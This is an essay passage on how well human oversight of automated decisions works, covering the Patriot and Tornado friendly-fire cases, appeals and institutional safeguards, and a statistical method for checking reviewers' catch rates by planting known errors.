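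Supervisors seem to notice when their control is only nominal. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. That response is reasonable, but it could be dangerous in a real job, because someone who believes they can't affect the result has less reason to pay attention. Weak causal power may therefore undermine fitting intentions as well.

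### Appeals and institutions

One reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors as they happen. When an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person needs someone who can listen, consider new evidence and change the decision. Where EU data protection law allows an organisation to make a significant decision about someone entirely by machine, it usually gives that person the right to demand human intervention and contest the result.

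An appeal avoids many of the difficulties of supervising a machine in real time. The reviewer has days instead of seconds, looks at one case that somebody has already questioned, and may learn facts the machine never had. A named person is also accountable for the decision. But an appeal helps only people who know they can complain and whose loss can be reversed, so it could not have helped the crew of the Tornado.

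Institutions can also deal with a whole class of error before it reaches an operator, whereas an individual supervisor has to spot each case under pressure. After the second shooting, the US Air Force barred the Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. The British inquiry led to recommendations that every aircraft test its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any transponder failure triggered a cockpit warning. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors for friendly aircraft.

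Rules that require a crew to ask permission before firing can have serious drawbacks. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for the crew to ask, so the Air Force's rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that needed to be intercepted.

Institutions can fail in the same ways as individuals. The Army had the test results, and Hawley had set out the dangers in a working paper in 1992, but the people with the power to act did not use what they knew. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, conditions that could lead crews to shoot down friendly aircraft still arose far too often. According to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly left out the human problems. An oversight body therefore needs causal power, knowledge and the will to act as much as an operator does. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt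 an algorithm, that people can actually perform the proposed oversight, and would then put that evidence before the public.

### Testing supervisors with planted errors

An organisation can produce such evidence by planting errors, as airports do with images of weapons. Suppose a company hides 29 wrong decisions in an AI system's ordinary output and its reviewers correct all of them. If the reviewers' true catch rate were 90%, and each error were a separate test, the probability of a perfect score would be:

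0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

If a company's reviewers catch 90% of errors, the probability that they catch all 29 in a test is about 4.7%, and it is lower if their true rate is below 90%. If they do catch all 29, the company can therefore be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of similar errors. With 28 errors the probability would be about 5.2%, so 29 is the smallest number that works. To show a catch rate of at least h, the company needs enough errors, n, to make hⁿ no more than 0.05. It needs more if it wants to allow reviewers to miss one.

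| Catch rate to demonstrate | Planted errors, if reviewers miss none | Planted errors, if reviewers miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The company should decide in advance how many errors the test will include and how many misses it will allow. If it kept adding errors until the score looked good enough, the confidence level would no longer hold. A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one. Reviewers who catch 95% of errors would get a perfect score on 29 only about 23% of the time, so one miss does not show that a group of reviewers catches less than 90%.

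Reviewers can know that the company runs tests, but not which cases it has planted. If they could tell, they would examine those cases with unusual care, and the test wouldn't measure their normal work. Even an odd file name or a cluster of strange cases could reveal the test.

Planting too many errors at once would also distort the result, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. If the AI system normally errs 1% of the time, hiding 29 errors among 290 decisions would make errors about 11 times as common, while spreading them over 2,900 decisions would only double the rate. The planted errors must also be as varied and as hard to spot as the ones that matter. Catching 29 spelling mistakes does not show whether a reviewer would notice a forged invoice, and using the same forgery 29 times would mostly test whether the reviewer had learned to recognise it.

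A reviewer who rejected everything would also catch every error, so the company has to count how often reviewers reverse correct decisions too. If a machine errs 1% of the time and a reviewer catches 90% of those errors, the review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer reverses fewer than about 0.9% of the machine's correct decisions. Demonstrating that with the same confidence would take about 330 correct decisions with no reversals.

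The test should follow each case to its outcome. An error counts as missed if a manager overrules the reviewer's correction or the correction arrives after the payment has gone out. A perfect score then shows that reviewers had enough information, time, ability and authority to correct errors of that kind under those conditions. The company also needs a reliable way to remove any planted error that gets through before it harms someone.

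A weapon's operators should be tested in a simulator to see whether they catch its errors. The Army could have shown Patriot crews 29 friendly aircraft that the software had labelled as missiles, spread across long, quiet shifts, and included some real attacks to identify anyone who simply never fired. Much of its evidence about operators came instead from questionnaires, and Hawley warned that people new to a system "don't know what they don't know." Crews in the simulator would have needed the same gaps in their information as the battery in Kuwait, and the same time to decide. Catching all 29 errors with a minute for each decision would be weak evidence that they could do it in ten seconds.
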